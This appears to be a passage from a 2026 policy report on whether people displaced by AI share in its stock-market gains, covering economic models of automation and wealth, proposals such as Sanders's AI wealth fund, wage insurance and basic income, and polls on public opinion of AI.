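The people who lose work later may also differ from those who lose it first. In *Workforce in motion*, a forecast from the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million workers in declining occupations may have to change jobs over the next decade. More than 70% of the declining employment could be in the lowest-paid two-fifths of jobs, mainly in office support, retail and transport. The forecast covers other automation and long-term trends as well as AI.

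### Do these workers own stock?

Young people who cannot find white-collar work are often well educated. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that 63% of employed graduates aged 22 to 27 work in professional, management, business or financial jobs, compared with 17% of people the same age without a degree. Not all of these jobs are exposed to AI, since they include nursing and teaching. Meng and Chen also cite a 2026 comparison by Adam Ozimek and Nathan Goldschlag that found weaker employment among young adults both with and without degrees, so the problem may extend beyond office work.

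Educated people tend to own more stock, but mostly later in life. At 23, a graduate may have student debt and a 401(k) of $1,900, or no account at all if she has never had a full-time job. A 20% rise in AI companies' shares would add at most about $190 to that account. Graduates whose parents have large portfolios may be able to get help from them.

A slow start can also lower a worker's pay for years. In a 2012 paper on Canadian graduates, Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found that entering the job market in a recession lowered earnings by about 9% at first, and that the gap took about ten years to close. If the gap shrank evenly, a graduate with a starting salary of $60,000 would lose nearly $30,000 in total. She would also have less to invest during the years when her savings have longest to grow.

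Exposure to AI and ownership of assets appear to overlap much more when age is ignored. *AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025), an International Monetary Fund working paper, studied 28,588 British employees surveyed between 2016 and 2020. About 60% of workers near the 90th percentile of income had jobs that were highly exposed to AI, compared with 15% near the 10th percentile. The high earners also had the most wealth and held the largest part of it in assets such as shares, whose value AI might raise.

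On that evidence, the people with the most to lose from AI could be the best protected against it. But so far in the United States, experienced workers in exposed occupations have generally kept their jobs. A 45-year-old software manager may gain from her shares while her firm hires fewer 23-year-olds, who own almost no stock.

If AI began to replace senior professionals, more of the displaced workers would own stock, but they would also lose more pay. The median stock-owning family in the top tenth by income would receive $8,200 from the trillion dollars, or about 5% of a lost salary of $150,000.

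### Models of automation and ownership

Several economic models trace these effects over decades, including changes in wages and savings that the simple formula leaves out. They differ mainly in who gets the gains from cheaper production.

In the textbook model, automation makes firms want more machines and software. Savers eventually supply as much money as firms want without demanding a higher return, so all the productivity gains end up in wages. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, change one assumption. In their model households sometimes lose their fortunes, for instance because an heir spends the money. This limits the supply of savings, so when firms compete for it the return on wealth rises and stays higher:

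r − ρ = p × σ × α

Moll and colleagues assume that a household has a 4.5% chance of losing its wealth each year, and they set their measure of how much extra return people need before they will postpone spending to 2. With those values, if the share of income that goes to owners of capital after wear and tear rises from 20% to 30%, the gap between the return on wealth and the rate at which households discount the future grows from 1.8 to 2.7 percentage points. If the discount rate stays the same, the extra 0.9 points give $90,000 a year to a household with $10 million and $90 to one with $10,000. The richer household can also reinvest its gain, so wealth becomes more concentrated over time.

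Moll and his co-authors then applied a fuller version of the model to the automation of routine work in the United States between 1980 and 2014. Over that period, the part of national income that did not go to labour rose from 34.5% to 42.8%. In the long run, the model predicts these changes in total income, from both work and wealth:

| Position in the income distribution | Predicted change in income |
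|---|---|
| Below the middle | down 5–10% |
| 50th to 80th percentile | little change |
| Lower half of the top 1% | up about 20% |
| Top 0.1% | up about 55% |

Every group gained something from higher returns on wealth. For the lower half, this was too little to make up for lower wages, partly because these households held mostly safe assets such as bonds. In the textbook model, the same automation raised incomes by 10% to 18% at every level.

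The result therefore depends on how easily savings expand. A limited supply of savings seems more realistic, and incomes since 1980 followed a similar pattern. But the model compares a starting point with an end point, and it takes far longer to get from one to the other than inequality took to rise. It also leaves out other technologies that raised the pay of high earners. The model is better evidence that the effect can be large than that it will work the same way with AI.

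Rockall and colleagues adapted this model to Britain and to AI, which affects better-paid jobs. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 100 if one person has everything. They assumed that AI would raise capital's share of income as much as earlier automation did.

| Scenario for Britain | Wage inequality | Wealth inequality |
|---|---|---|
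| Earlier automation | up 2.1 points | up 6.9 points |
| AI replaces work | down 1.7 points | up 7.2 points |
| AI also makes some workers more productive | down 0.2 points | up by a similar amount |

In the model, when AI only replaces work, high earners lose wages but more than make up for it with income from their wealth. None of the other models gives better support to the idea that workers who lose pay can gain as owners, but this result applies to people who were already rich. The model also has no unemployment. Its workers lose some of their tasks and accept lower pay, so it leaves out people like graduates who can't find a job and lose everything they would have earned.

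In Bayraktar's model, a worker's chance of getting back into a good job matters as well as what she owns. His baseline assumes that automation makes it harder for low-skilled workers to become high-skilled, and about 69% of households end up low-skilled. If AI instead helps workers become high-skilled, total consumption and output are substantially higher at the same level of automation.

Foreign ownership can make the problem worse over time. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) simulates a country whose companies belong to households, the government and foreigners. In one version, the country imports its AI, as Britain mostly does, and pays foreign owners fees worth about an eighth of its output. Those owners use their surplus to buy shares in the country's companies, while households that run short of cash have to sell theirs. Foreigners end up with about 70% of the country's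 capital. If the fees grow to a quarter of output as automation spreads, foreigners end up with almost all of it.

When the country owns the AI, the fees stay at home and the problem becomes inequality among its households. With little redistribution, the richest 1% in Wossnig's simulation hold about 24% of wealth. In the United States they hold closer to a third, so the simulation may understate inequality there. The model assumes that the economy always produces as much as it can and values shares at the cost of the equipment behind them, so it cannot show a recession or a stock-market boom. Wossnig presents the results as comparisons between policies, not forecasts.

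### Does owners' spending help workers?

People who own no stock may still gain if stockholders spend more and employers hire more staff to meet the demand. Peck and Phillips reported that Federal Reserve research found each extra dollar of stock-market wealth raises spending by about a cent. The effect is small partly because most of the gains go to rich households, which spend a smaller share of any extra money.

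If each dollar of stock gains raises annual spending by a cent, the record $10.7 trillion gain in the second quarter of 2026 would add about $107 billion a year, roughly half a percent of consumer spending. If half of that spending went to pay, as it does in the economy as a whole, it would cover the cost of employing about 760,000 workers at the median full-time wage, about half the number of white-collar jobs that Burning Glass considers missing.

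The true effect on jobs was probably smaller. AI accounted for only part of the rise in share prices, and some of the spending went to imports. Extra spending can also raise prices instead of creating jobs, and inflation was already high. A fall in the market reverses the effect. AI shares lost about $6 trillion by mid-November. If that loss lasted and owners reacted to losses as they do to gains, yearly spending would fall by $60 billion.

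Krishna Guha, an economist at the investment bank Evercore ISI, thinks the effect is much larger. He told Peck that gains in wealth account for half of the growth in consumption. Suppose consumer spending of about $22 trillion grows by 2.5% a year after inflation, or $550 billion. If stock owners spend one cent of each dollar they gain, they would have to gain more than $27 trillion in a year to produce half of that growth. So if Guha is right, owners spend more than a cent per dollar or are still spending gains from earlier years.

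The answer also depends on whether AI creates new profit or only moves money from workers to owners. Suppose AI moves $100 a year from pay to profit, and 62% of that profit belongs to American households. If shares trade at 20 times yearly profit, these households become $1,240 richer and spend about $12 more a year. A displaced worker with few savings who loses that $100 might easily cut her spending by $50. In this example, AI would have to create at least $4 of profit for every $1 of lost pay for owners' extra spending to make up for workers' lost spending.

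The trillion-dollar example, with $100 billion of lost pay, passes that test easily. Total spending would rise, which would create jobs for some displaced workers. But the jobs would depend on what the owners wanted to buy. The share of people taking more out of their investment accounts than they put in has doubled since 2019, led by richer people aged 65 and over, according to JPMorgan Chase data that Peck and Phillips cite. If they spend their gains on travel and health care, a graduate who hoped to become a programmer might find work in a hotel or a clinic instead, probably for less money.

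## What would give displaced workers a share of AI profits?

Politicians, economists and AI labs have proposed spreading ownership of AI companies more widely, or taxing AI profits and paying out the money. Most of these plans would pay everyone, which is simple but leaves little for each person. Paying only displaced workers would require identifying them, which is hard because many are young people who were never hired.

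| Proposal | Who gets the money | Aimed at displaced workers? | Earliest payment | Who bears the cost | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public fund with half of AI companies' stock | Everyone | No | When companies pay dividends | Existing shareholders | Less investment, political control |
| Companies give the government up to 5% | Unclear | No | Unknown | Existing shareholders | Regulator becomes part-owner |
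| Company pledges | Whoever the company chooses | Possibly | After very large profits | Existing shareholders | Companies can back out |
| Accounts for children | Children born 2025–2028 | No | 2043 | Taxpayers | Favours families who can add money |
| Private shares in retirement accounts | Savers | No | Usually at retirement | Savers | Risk and high fees |
| Employee ownership | The firm's staff | Only at firms that gain | After leaving the firm | The firm's owners | Job and savings at the same firm |
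| Cash for everyone from taxes | Everyone | No | Within a year or two | Mostly owners of capital | Cost, capital moving abroad |
| Wage insurance from taxes | People who take a worse-paid job | Yes | Within months | Depends on the tax | Misses people never hired |

### Half of the stock

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has proposed the largest transfer. His June 2026 bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on AI companies, paid in stock, and put the shares in a public wealth fund. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argued that AI draws on humanity's collective knowledge, so its wealth should benefit everyone. The bill covers companies with at least $200 million in yearly sales from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics, according to its official summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. A company like Amazon would have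 to split off its AI business, and the fund would own half of it.

Bernie Sanders's proposed AI sovereign wealth fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year, according to his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The fund would hold half of the stock in the companies it covers, so those companies would have to be worth $14 trillion in total. Anthropic and OpenAI account for less than a quarter of that.

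Counting shares not yet issued, Anthropic was worth $1.6 trillion on November 20, when its shares closed at $88.91, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*. The price passed $110 on December 1, as Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, noted, which makes the company worth about $2 trillion. OpenAI raised money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. For the roughly 270 million adults in the United States, the sum is:

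half of ($2.0 trillion + $1.25 trillion) ≈ $1.6 trillion

$1.6 trillion ÷ 270 million ≈ $6,000 per adult

4% of $6,000 = $240 a year

| What the fund holds | Value of the fund | Per adult | Yearly payment at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $0.06 trillion | $230 | $9 |
| 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic | $0.16 trillion | $600 | $24 |
| Half of OpenAI and Anthropic | $1.6 trillion | $6,000 | $240 |
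| The same plus half of SpaceX | $2.5 trillion | $9,300 | $370 |
| Half of all AI businesses (Sanders's estimate) | $7 trillion | $26,000 | $1,040 |

*SpaceX is at its listing value of $1.8 trillion, including its rocket and satellite businesses, which the bill would leave out.*

These figures may be too high. Pejic expects OpenAI to be worth much less than $1.25 trillion if it lists on the stock market, and investors would probably pay less for any company once the government could outvote them.

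The $240 would replace about 1% of a $20,000 loss in pay. If the full $65 billion paid out each year went only to five million workers who had each lost $20,000, each would receive $13,000, or nearly two-thirds of the loss.

### Where the cash would come from

According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the fund could not sell its shares, so it would depend on dividends, and Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms are unprofitable. To pay the government $65 billion a year, Anthropic and OpenAI would have to pay their other shareholders $65 billion too. That $130 billion total exceeds their combined sales, which were about $27 billion in the third quarter.

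Nvidia could afford a 4% dividend and still have money to invest. At the end of November, its yearly profit, at the latest quarterly rate, was about 7% of its market value. Its current dividend is about 0.65%. For the next few years, then, most of the money in a fund that shares AI profits with displaced workers would have to come from chipmakers.

OpenAI has suggested a smaller version. In an April 2026 policy paper, it proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. By July it was in early talks about giving the government 5% of the company, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that other leading AI companies also give 5%, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026).

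President Trump told reporters in June that AI companies could give "pieces" of themselves to the public. He had ordered a plan for a national wealth fund in February 2025, but no fund existed when he spoke, Columbia Gorge News reported.

The government already owns about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. It took the stake in August 2025 in exchange for $8.9 billion, mostly subsidies that Congress had already approved. Intel had suspended its dividend the year before, and the government has no plan for passing gains on the shares to citizens. In an op-ed for The Information, Scott Stanford objected that all these plans leave the stock with the government, with no explanation of how a person would ever get a dollar from it. He is right about Intel and about OpenAI's offer as the press has described it, but Sanders's bill does provide for direct payments. The bill also lets the government spend the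 money on health care, education and housing, and it doesn't fix how much goes to each.

### What Alaska and Norway have paid

Alaska has sent its residents a yearly cheque since 1982. Voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's oil and mineral royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which now has over $89 billion. The dividend was $1,000 in both 1982 and 2025, but inflation over that period reduced the value of $1,000 by about 70%.

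The Alaska Permanent Fund holds about $120,000 for each Alaskan, about 25 times what a fund that owned half of OpenAI and Anthropic would hold for each American. It gives the state about 5% of its average value every year, or roughly $5,000 per resident, and most of that now pays for public services. In 1999, 83% of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on the state government. But after oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the 2016 dividend to residents. The state's supreme court upheld the veto, and legislators have argued over the dividend's size almost every year since. A popular payment can last for decades, but its size depends on what else the government needs to pay for.

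Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with similar states and found that Alaska's dividend had not reduced overall employment, though more people worked part-time. That is some reassurance about universal payments, but the cheques are small, and larger ones might have a different effect.

Norway's sovereign wealth fund is worth roughly $2 trillion, more than $350,000 for each Norwegian. It helps pay for the public services and benefits that unemployed people rely on, but doesn't send cheques to citizens. Texas and New Mexico also have state funds, which they use mainly for education, according to Fortune (2026).

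Alaska and Norway both used publicly owned oil money to buy a wide range of assets. Norway's fund invests only abroad and may not hold more than 10% of the voting shares in a company. Sanders's fund would take its shares from private owners, hold half of each company and put everything into one industry.

### Investment, control and risk

The bill's effect on investment depends on how it treats new shares. A one-time tax on existing stock takes wealth from its owners but doesn't change what a new data centre will earn. However, the bill would require companies to keep the government's stake at 50% whenever they issued more shares, according to *An End to AI Competition*, a critique from the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank.

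Suppose the government owns half of an AI company worth $1 billion. The company sells $100 million of new shares to build a data centre, and must give the government the same number of shares free. If the data centre is worth what it cost, the company is now worth $1.1 billion. The government's stake is worth $550 million, the new investors' stake is worth $100 million, and the other original owners' stake has fallen from $500 million to $450 million. Those owners avoid a loss only if the data centre is worth at least $200 million.

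The problem does not arise if the company pays with its own profits or with loans, because the government then bears half of the cost. The rule would therefore hurt young companies that rely on investors' money more than established ones like Nvidia. The $200 million threshold would also discourage growth, since the owners of a start-up with $199 million of AI sales could lose half of their stake if it sold another $1 million.

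The fund's seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares and put representatives on company boards. According to American Action Forum, these representatives would have to pursue goals such as worker welfare and public safety even when that hurt the company financially. Sanders considers this a main purpose of the bill. He told reporters that the commission could work to stop decisions that would cause widespread job loss. Workers might well prefer keeping their jobs to getting a cheque, but blocking job cuts would also reduce the profits that pay for the cheques.

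American Action Forum also warned that one owner with seats on rivals' boards could weaken competition. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate the companies, but critics doubt that anyone could enforce this ban when all the commission's representatives have the same goals. Weaker competition would matter to people who own no shares, since they gain from AI mainly through lower prices.

A small stake creates a conflict of interest too. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, pointed out that the government would both regulate OpenAI and own part of it. Non-voting shares, like Alphabet's Class C, would remove the political control but not the interest in a high share price. Norway has had this problem with stakes of around 1%. In November 2025 its parliament suspended the ethical rules for excluding companies from its sovereign wealth fund,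 after the government warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in technology giants such as Microsoft and Amazon.

Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, argued that government ownership would give Washington a reason to make sure AI companies never fail. The bill bans bailouts with the fund's money, but Congress could still rescue a company with other money.

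Sanders's office answers concerns about risk by saying that companies, not the government, would bear any losses. The Treasury would pay nothing for the shares, so it couldn't lose money on them, but households and public services that came to depend on the income could lose some of it. A payment set at 4% of Nvidia's value at the time would have fallen by almost half between early October and November 20, 2026. Alaska limits such swings by basing withdrawals from its fund on the fund's average value over five years.

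Existing savers would also pay for the transfer. CalPERS could lose up to half of its $65.2 billion of AI holdings, and taxpayers would have to help cover the loss. But foreigners own about a third of listed American stock and would bear about that share of the cost, so Americans as a group would gain.

Roll Call thought the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

### Pledges from the companies

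In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon, Ben Garfinkel and colleagues at Oxford proposed that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of any enormous future profits. Signing costs little when such profits seem unlikely, so a company might agree to terms it would resist once rich.

"The Windfall Clause" gives an example schedule that works like income-tax brackets. A company gives nothing until its profit reaches 0.1% of the world's economic output, then 1% of profit above that level, 20% of profit above 1% of world output, and 50% of profit above 10%. With world output at about $120 trillion, the first threshold is $120 billion a year. Nvidia, which earns about $261 billion a year at its latest quarterly rate, would owe about $1.4 billion, and the AI labs would owe nothing. A company would need more than $1.2 trillion in yearly profit to reach the 20% bracket,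 so the clause is mainly insurance against an extreme future and would do little for people losing work now.

No leading AI company has publicly signed such a clause, but OpenAI once had something similar. From 2019 it capped investors' returns, with the earliest investors limited to 100 times their money, and anything above the cap was to go to its nonprofit. OpenAI replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares in its 2025 reorganisation. Promises that can be renegotiated are least reliable once the profits arrive, and that includes the share pledges made by Anthropic's co-founders.

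### Shares for individuals

The 2025 tax law created investment accounts for children called Trump Accounts. The Treasury puts $1,000 into an account for each American citizen born from 2025 to 2028, and the money must go into low-cost funds that track an index of mainly American companies. Children generally cannot withdraw anything before the year they turn 18, which is 2043 for those born in 2025. At about 3.6 million births a year, the programme costs around $3.6 billion annually.

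If the money grows by 5% a year after inflation, $1,000 becomes about $2,400 in 18 years. In an S&P 500 fund, a 20% rise in AI companies' shares would add less than $100 to a new account. Parents, relatives and employers may together add up to $5,000 a year, and adding the full amount every year would produce about $140,000 over the same period. The largest balances will belong to children whose families could afford to contribute. But the accounts give every eligible child some stock, including those whose parents own none.

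Another idea is to let ordinary savers buy into private companies before they list. In August 2025 Trump ordered regulators to make it easier for 401(k) plans to hold private assets. If a worker with a $40,000 account had put 1% of it into Anthropic in March 2025, her $400 would have become at most about $7,000 by the listing. But nobody could have known to choose Anthropic, and a fund that spread the $400 over many start-ups would have earned much less. Some funds that sell private stakes to small savers charge nearly 3% a year, about a hundred times the fee on a cheap index fund. Anthropic and SpaceX have already listed, so new investors can no longer get the early gains from either company.

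Employee ownership is more closely tied to the workers whom AI replaces, because their own employer may keep the savings. About 6,500 American companies have employee stock ownership plans, which are trusts that hold company shares for the staff. Suppose a firm with 100 employees replaces 20 of them, each paid $50,000 a year, with software that costs $300,000 a year. Its annual profit rises by $700,000, or about $550,000 after federal tax. If the plan owns 30% of the firm and all 100 people have equal stakes, each person's share of the added profit is about $1,660 a year. The 20 who were laid off each lose a $50,000 salary, and the plan can make them wait more than five years before it starts paying them for their shares.

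Employee ownership plans may do more for workers by protecting their jobs. Fidan Kurtulus and Douglas Kruse found that firms with employee ownership cut fewer jobs than other firms in the recessions of 2001 and 2008. But workers can lose their jobs and savings at the same time, as happened at the energy company Enron, where employees' retirement accounts were mostly in company stock when it collapsed in 2001.

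### Cash and wage insurance

A government can also tax AI profits and pay people directly, without changing who owns the companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, may be necessary if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. He suggested funding it with taxes on the relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax, Roll Call reported.

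A basic income of $1,000 a month for each adult would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, seven times what the federal government collects in corporate tax. The government therefore could not afford a payment large enough to replace a salary unless AI made the economy far larger. A tax on AI sales would not raise much yet. A 10% tax on Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue would raise about $11 billion a year, or $40 per adult, and customers would pay part of it through higher prices.

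Wage insurance costs far less because it pays only people who have lost income. If a worker loses a $65,000 job and takes one that pays $45,000, insurance that covers half the gap pays her $10,000 a year. If five million workers each lost $20,000 a year, covering half the loss would cost $50 billion a year, about 11% of current federal corporate tax receipts.

The United States has tried wage insurance on a small scale. A programme for workers who had lost jobs to foreign trade paid those aged 50 or over half of the gap between their old and new wages for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000, if their new job paid no more than $50,000. Using census records, Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found that eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in the long run, and that the programme paid for itself through higher tax receipts and lower benefit payments. The results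 may not apply to workers displaced by AI, particularly if AI reduces the number of jobs available.

Applicants to that programme also had to show that trade had caused their layoffs. Proving that AI caused a layoff would be harder, since an employer can blame interest rates or weak sales. Congress could avoid the problem by covering every laid-off worker, but that would cost more.

Wage insurance does not cover people who were never hired, because they have no old wage to compare with the new one. Unemployment benefits usually exclude them for the same reason. If early losses continue to fall on young people looking for their first office job, a programme for displaced workers would need to include new graduates and school-leavers, perhaps by subsidising the firms that hire them. A universal payment would reach them without an eligibility test, but at $240 a year it would replace almost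 none of a first salary.

### If AI did almost all the work

In their September 2026 paper, *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Jakub Growiec, Klaus Prettner and Maciej Szkróbka ask which policies would still reduce inequality if machines could do every valuable task better than people. They start by assuming that production needs both physical equipment and thinking, and that either people or AI can supply the thinking.

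As AI improves, thinking becomes abundant because companies can copy software onto any suitable machine. Chips, data centres and robots stay scarce, so their owners collect a growing share of all income. In the long run that share approaches 100%, while the shares going to human work and AI software approach zero.

In this setting, a tax on the use of AI software may at first reduce inequality more than a general capital tax, because fewer people own AI than own other capital. Some economists call it a token tax, after the small units of text that models process. The tax loses its effect as AI software's share of income shrinks, and Growiec and his co-authors rank it as the least effective policy they studied.

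One of the two policies they found most likely to work in the long run is a basic income paid for by taxing capital. Suppose one of ten families earns $1 million from capital and the other nine earn nothing. A 50% tax, shared equally, gives each family $50,000, so the rich family ends up with $550,000 and the others with $50,000. This halves the gap from $1 million to $500,000, and a higher tax rate would shrink it further. The payments have to rise with capital income, because a fixed sum would become trivial in a fast-growing economy.

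Another option is universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share of the capital itself. Their payments then grow automatically with profits, and because people already own their part, the government has less need for high taxes that drive investment abroad. People must not be able to sell or accumulate these shares, or ownership would become concentrated again. A displaced worker therefore could not cash in her share during an emergency, the way many workers now cash in a 401(k).

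Growiec and his co-authors mention that a single country could base each company's contribution on its sales there instead of on where it has its headquarters, which would keep companies from avoiding their contributions by moving abroad.

The paper gives the direction of changes but not dollar amounts. It leaves out how much people would save or invest under each policy, and it assumes that, without new policy, capital stays as unequally divided as it is now. Its conclusions also depend on hardware staying scarce while software becomes cheap. That resembles 2026, when Nvidia earns large profits and the labs don't. If this continues, a fund with stakes only in OpenAI and Anthropic would miss the companies that earn the profits. Sanders's broader fund, which includes data centres and computing infrastructure, would come closer to owning them.

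## Does concentrated ownership weaken public support for AI?

Apart from the investment accounts for children, Congress has adopted none of the plans for spreading AI's gains. One argument for such plans is that AI companies need them too. If AI holds down pay and pushes up electricity bills while the profits go to a small group of shareholders, voters have little reason to accept it and may elect politicians who restrict it. Lichtenberg (2026) gives roughly this explanation for opposition to data centres in *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash*, arguing that local people bear the costs immediately while others get the gains.

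This argument works only if people notice their losses, blame them on AI or its owners, and can get politicians to act. It also implies that people who own part of the gains will be friendlier to AI.

### What people think AI is doing to them

American opinion of AI is poor and getting worse. In March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Opinion worsened even as the proportion who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% over the same year, as Quinnipiac University (2026) reported.

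Other polls had similar results. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 42% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, while 18% expected a positive one. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported an October poll by the Associated Press and the research group NORC, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast.

Many people expect AI to cause losses that they have not yet felt. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 72% agreed that AI would mean fewer job opportunities. But Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* cites a Gallup finding that only 1% of laid-off workers give AI as the main reason they lost their jobs. Some losses are hard to see. Lichtenberg reports that a study by the investment firm Apollo found slower pay growth since 2023 in the occupations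 most exposed to AI, with no significant fall in employment. A worker who gets a 2% raise instead of 4% may never connect the difference with AI.

The gains are also hard to see. In a Verasight poll about what had made people's finances better or worse, 17% said big technology companies such as Amazon and Google had made them better off, and 31% said worse off. More than half of American families own some stock, most of them through funds that hold these companies, so many people who gained from rising share prices apparently did not credit the companies.

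### Polls on sharing the gains

Verasight also asked 1,690 people about Senator Sanders's plan to make AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". Support was 64% among the half who read that Sanders had proposed the plan and 69% among the half who read only that "a Senator" had. Verasight recruits its panel partly by random mail and text message and partly online, and weights the answers to match the population.

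With about 850 people in each group, chance alone could produce a five-point gap. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports a larger difference among Republicans, whose support was 59% without Sanders's name and 48% with it.

The 69% figure probably overstates how many people are committed to the idea. The question did not mention that existing shareholders, including pension funds, would lose half of their stake, and it offered no "not sure" option. Verasight did offer a similar option when it asked, in the same survey, whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, and 56% said they didn't know enough to answer.

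Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) shows how much the question format matters. Two weeks earlier, the company had asked 1,000 adults to tick every policy they wanted from a list of seven. Only 40% ticked the most popular one, a tax on AI companies and data centres to pay everyone a dividend. Free retraining and easier access to unemployment benefits came within four points. Just 9% wanted the government to do nothing, and 18% wanted to ban AI.

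A survey of more than 2,000 adults for DealMaker, which sells technology for raising money from small investors, asked about a different way of sharing the gains. *Most Americans want retail investors to share in AI gains* (Randall, 2026) reports that 67% thought anyone who wants to invest in AI's growth should be able to. DealMaker would profit from wider access. It is also easy to agree that people should be allowed to invest, and respondents did not have to say who would pay.

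| What people supported | Pollster | Sample | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of AI companies' stock for a public fund, sponsor unnamed | Verasight | 849 | 69% |
| The same, with Sanders named | Verasight | 841 | 64% |
| Letting anyone who wishes invest in AI | DealMaker | over 2,000 | 67% |
| A direct financial benefit for everyone from AI companies' wealth | Just Capital | not given | 65% |
| A tax on AI companies and data centres to pay a dividend, ticked on a list of seven policies | Verasight | 1,000 | 40% |

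Young and old people prefer different plans. Among adults under 30, 81% supported the stock transfer when the question left out Sanders's name, compared with 62% of those 65 or over. In the DealMaker survey, support for open access to investing was lowest among Generation Z, at 55%, and highest among people 65 or over, at 78%. This is likely because a right to buy shares is worth more to people who already have savings.

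The largest of these surveys suggests that people prefer help for workers to public ownership. CSAIP, a group that develops policies for sharing AI's gains, worked with the polling firm Blue Rose Research to test 79 policies on 56,000 people. Respondents read a short argument for and against each policy, then had to choose a side. According to CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), 61 of the 79 still had more supporters than opponents. Programmes for workers, such as retraining, did significantly better than taxes or plans for public ownership. CSAIP thinks new taxes and ownership plans are less familiar, so opinions on them could change as people hear more.

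### Is the opposition about ownership?

Some polling links the two. According to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 55% of Americans who think AI will benefit everyone economically are optimistic about its long-term effects, while 69% of those who doubt this are pessimistic. In the DealMaker survey, 58% said AI's contribution to inequality affects their opinion of the leading AI companies.

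Neither result proves that concentrated ownership turns people against AI. Someone who dislikes AI for other reasons will probably also doubt that its benefits will be shared. Fears about jobs predict pessimism at least as well. Tech Newsday reports that three-quarters of people who are very worried about losing jobs to AI are pessimistic about it, compared with about a third of those who are not worried.

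People also have many worries about AI that have nothing to do with money. Verasight asked respondents how anxious they felt about AI in six areas.

| Area | Great deal of anxiety |
|---|---|
| Privacy and personal data | 33% |
| Whether information and media are genuine | 33% |
| Government and political decisions | 32% |
| Human relationships | 29% |
| Mental health | 25% |
| Employment and job security | 19% |

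Employment came last, but respondents may partly have been answering about their own situations, and retired people have no job to lose. In the same survey, 47% were very concerned about AI "leading to job loss" in general, close to the shares for biological or chemical weapons (48%) and AI that humans can no longer control (46%).

Older Americans own most stock, yet 94% of those aged 65 or over wanted independent experts to review the most powerful AI models before release, compared with 84% of adults under 30. This is only weak evidence against the idea that owning stock makes people more tolerant of AI, because age affects opinions in many other ways. It does suggest that a large portfolio doesn't remove worries about safety.

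Distrust of the companies is also widespread. In one survey, 43% of respondents thought AI companies proposed regulations mainly to help themselves, and 9% thought they did so mainly to protect the public. Some of that distrust may come from seeing founders get very rich, but the survey had no question about this.

### Does owning shares change people's politics?

Shareholders tend to vote for right-wing parties, but people who already lean right may be more likely to buy shares. Two experiments avoided this problem by giving shares to randomly chosen people.

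For *Valuing Peace*, Jha and Shayo (2019) recruited 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters before the 2015 election. They offered 1,036 of them $50 or $100 to hold in Israeli or Palestinian shares and share indexes, and the rest formed a control group. For up to seven weeks, participants decided each week whether to buy or sell. The researchers asked about politics in separate surveys so that people would not link the questions to the trading.

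Offering people shares reduced the vote for right-wing parties, which were sceptical of peace talks, by 4 to 5 percentage points, from 36% in the control group. It raised the vote for parties that wanted to restart the talks by 4 to 6 points, from 25%. The researchers arranged for some participants to sell all their shares before election day, and those participants' votes shifted at least as much, so people weren't simply voting to protect their own $100. Trading seems to have made them think more about what the conflict cost the whole economy. The effect on voting intentions was still there a year later.

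An AI company might hope that shareholders would likewise come to see restrictions on AI as a cost to the economy. But the participants' views on redistribution moved slightly to the right, if at all, so the experiment gives less reason to expect that small shareholders would support giving more of the gains to people without shares.

Yotam Margalit and Moses Shayo tested whether investing changes people's economic opinions, using a sample of 2,700 adults in England. They assigned 1,560 of them to invest over six weeks, most with £50 of real money. Some traded shares in companies such as Apple and Rolls-Royce, some traded similar shares with pretend money, and others put real money into assets that followed the results of American baseball teams. The researchers report their results in *How financial markets shape social values and political views*, on VoxEU.

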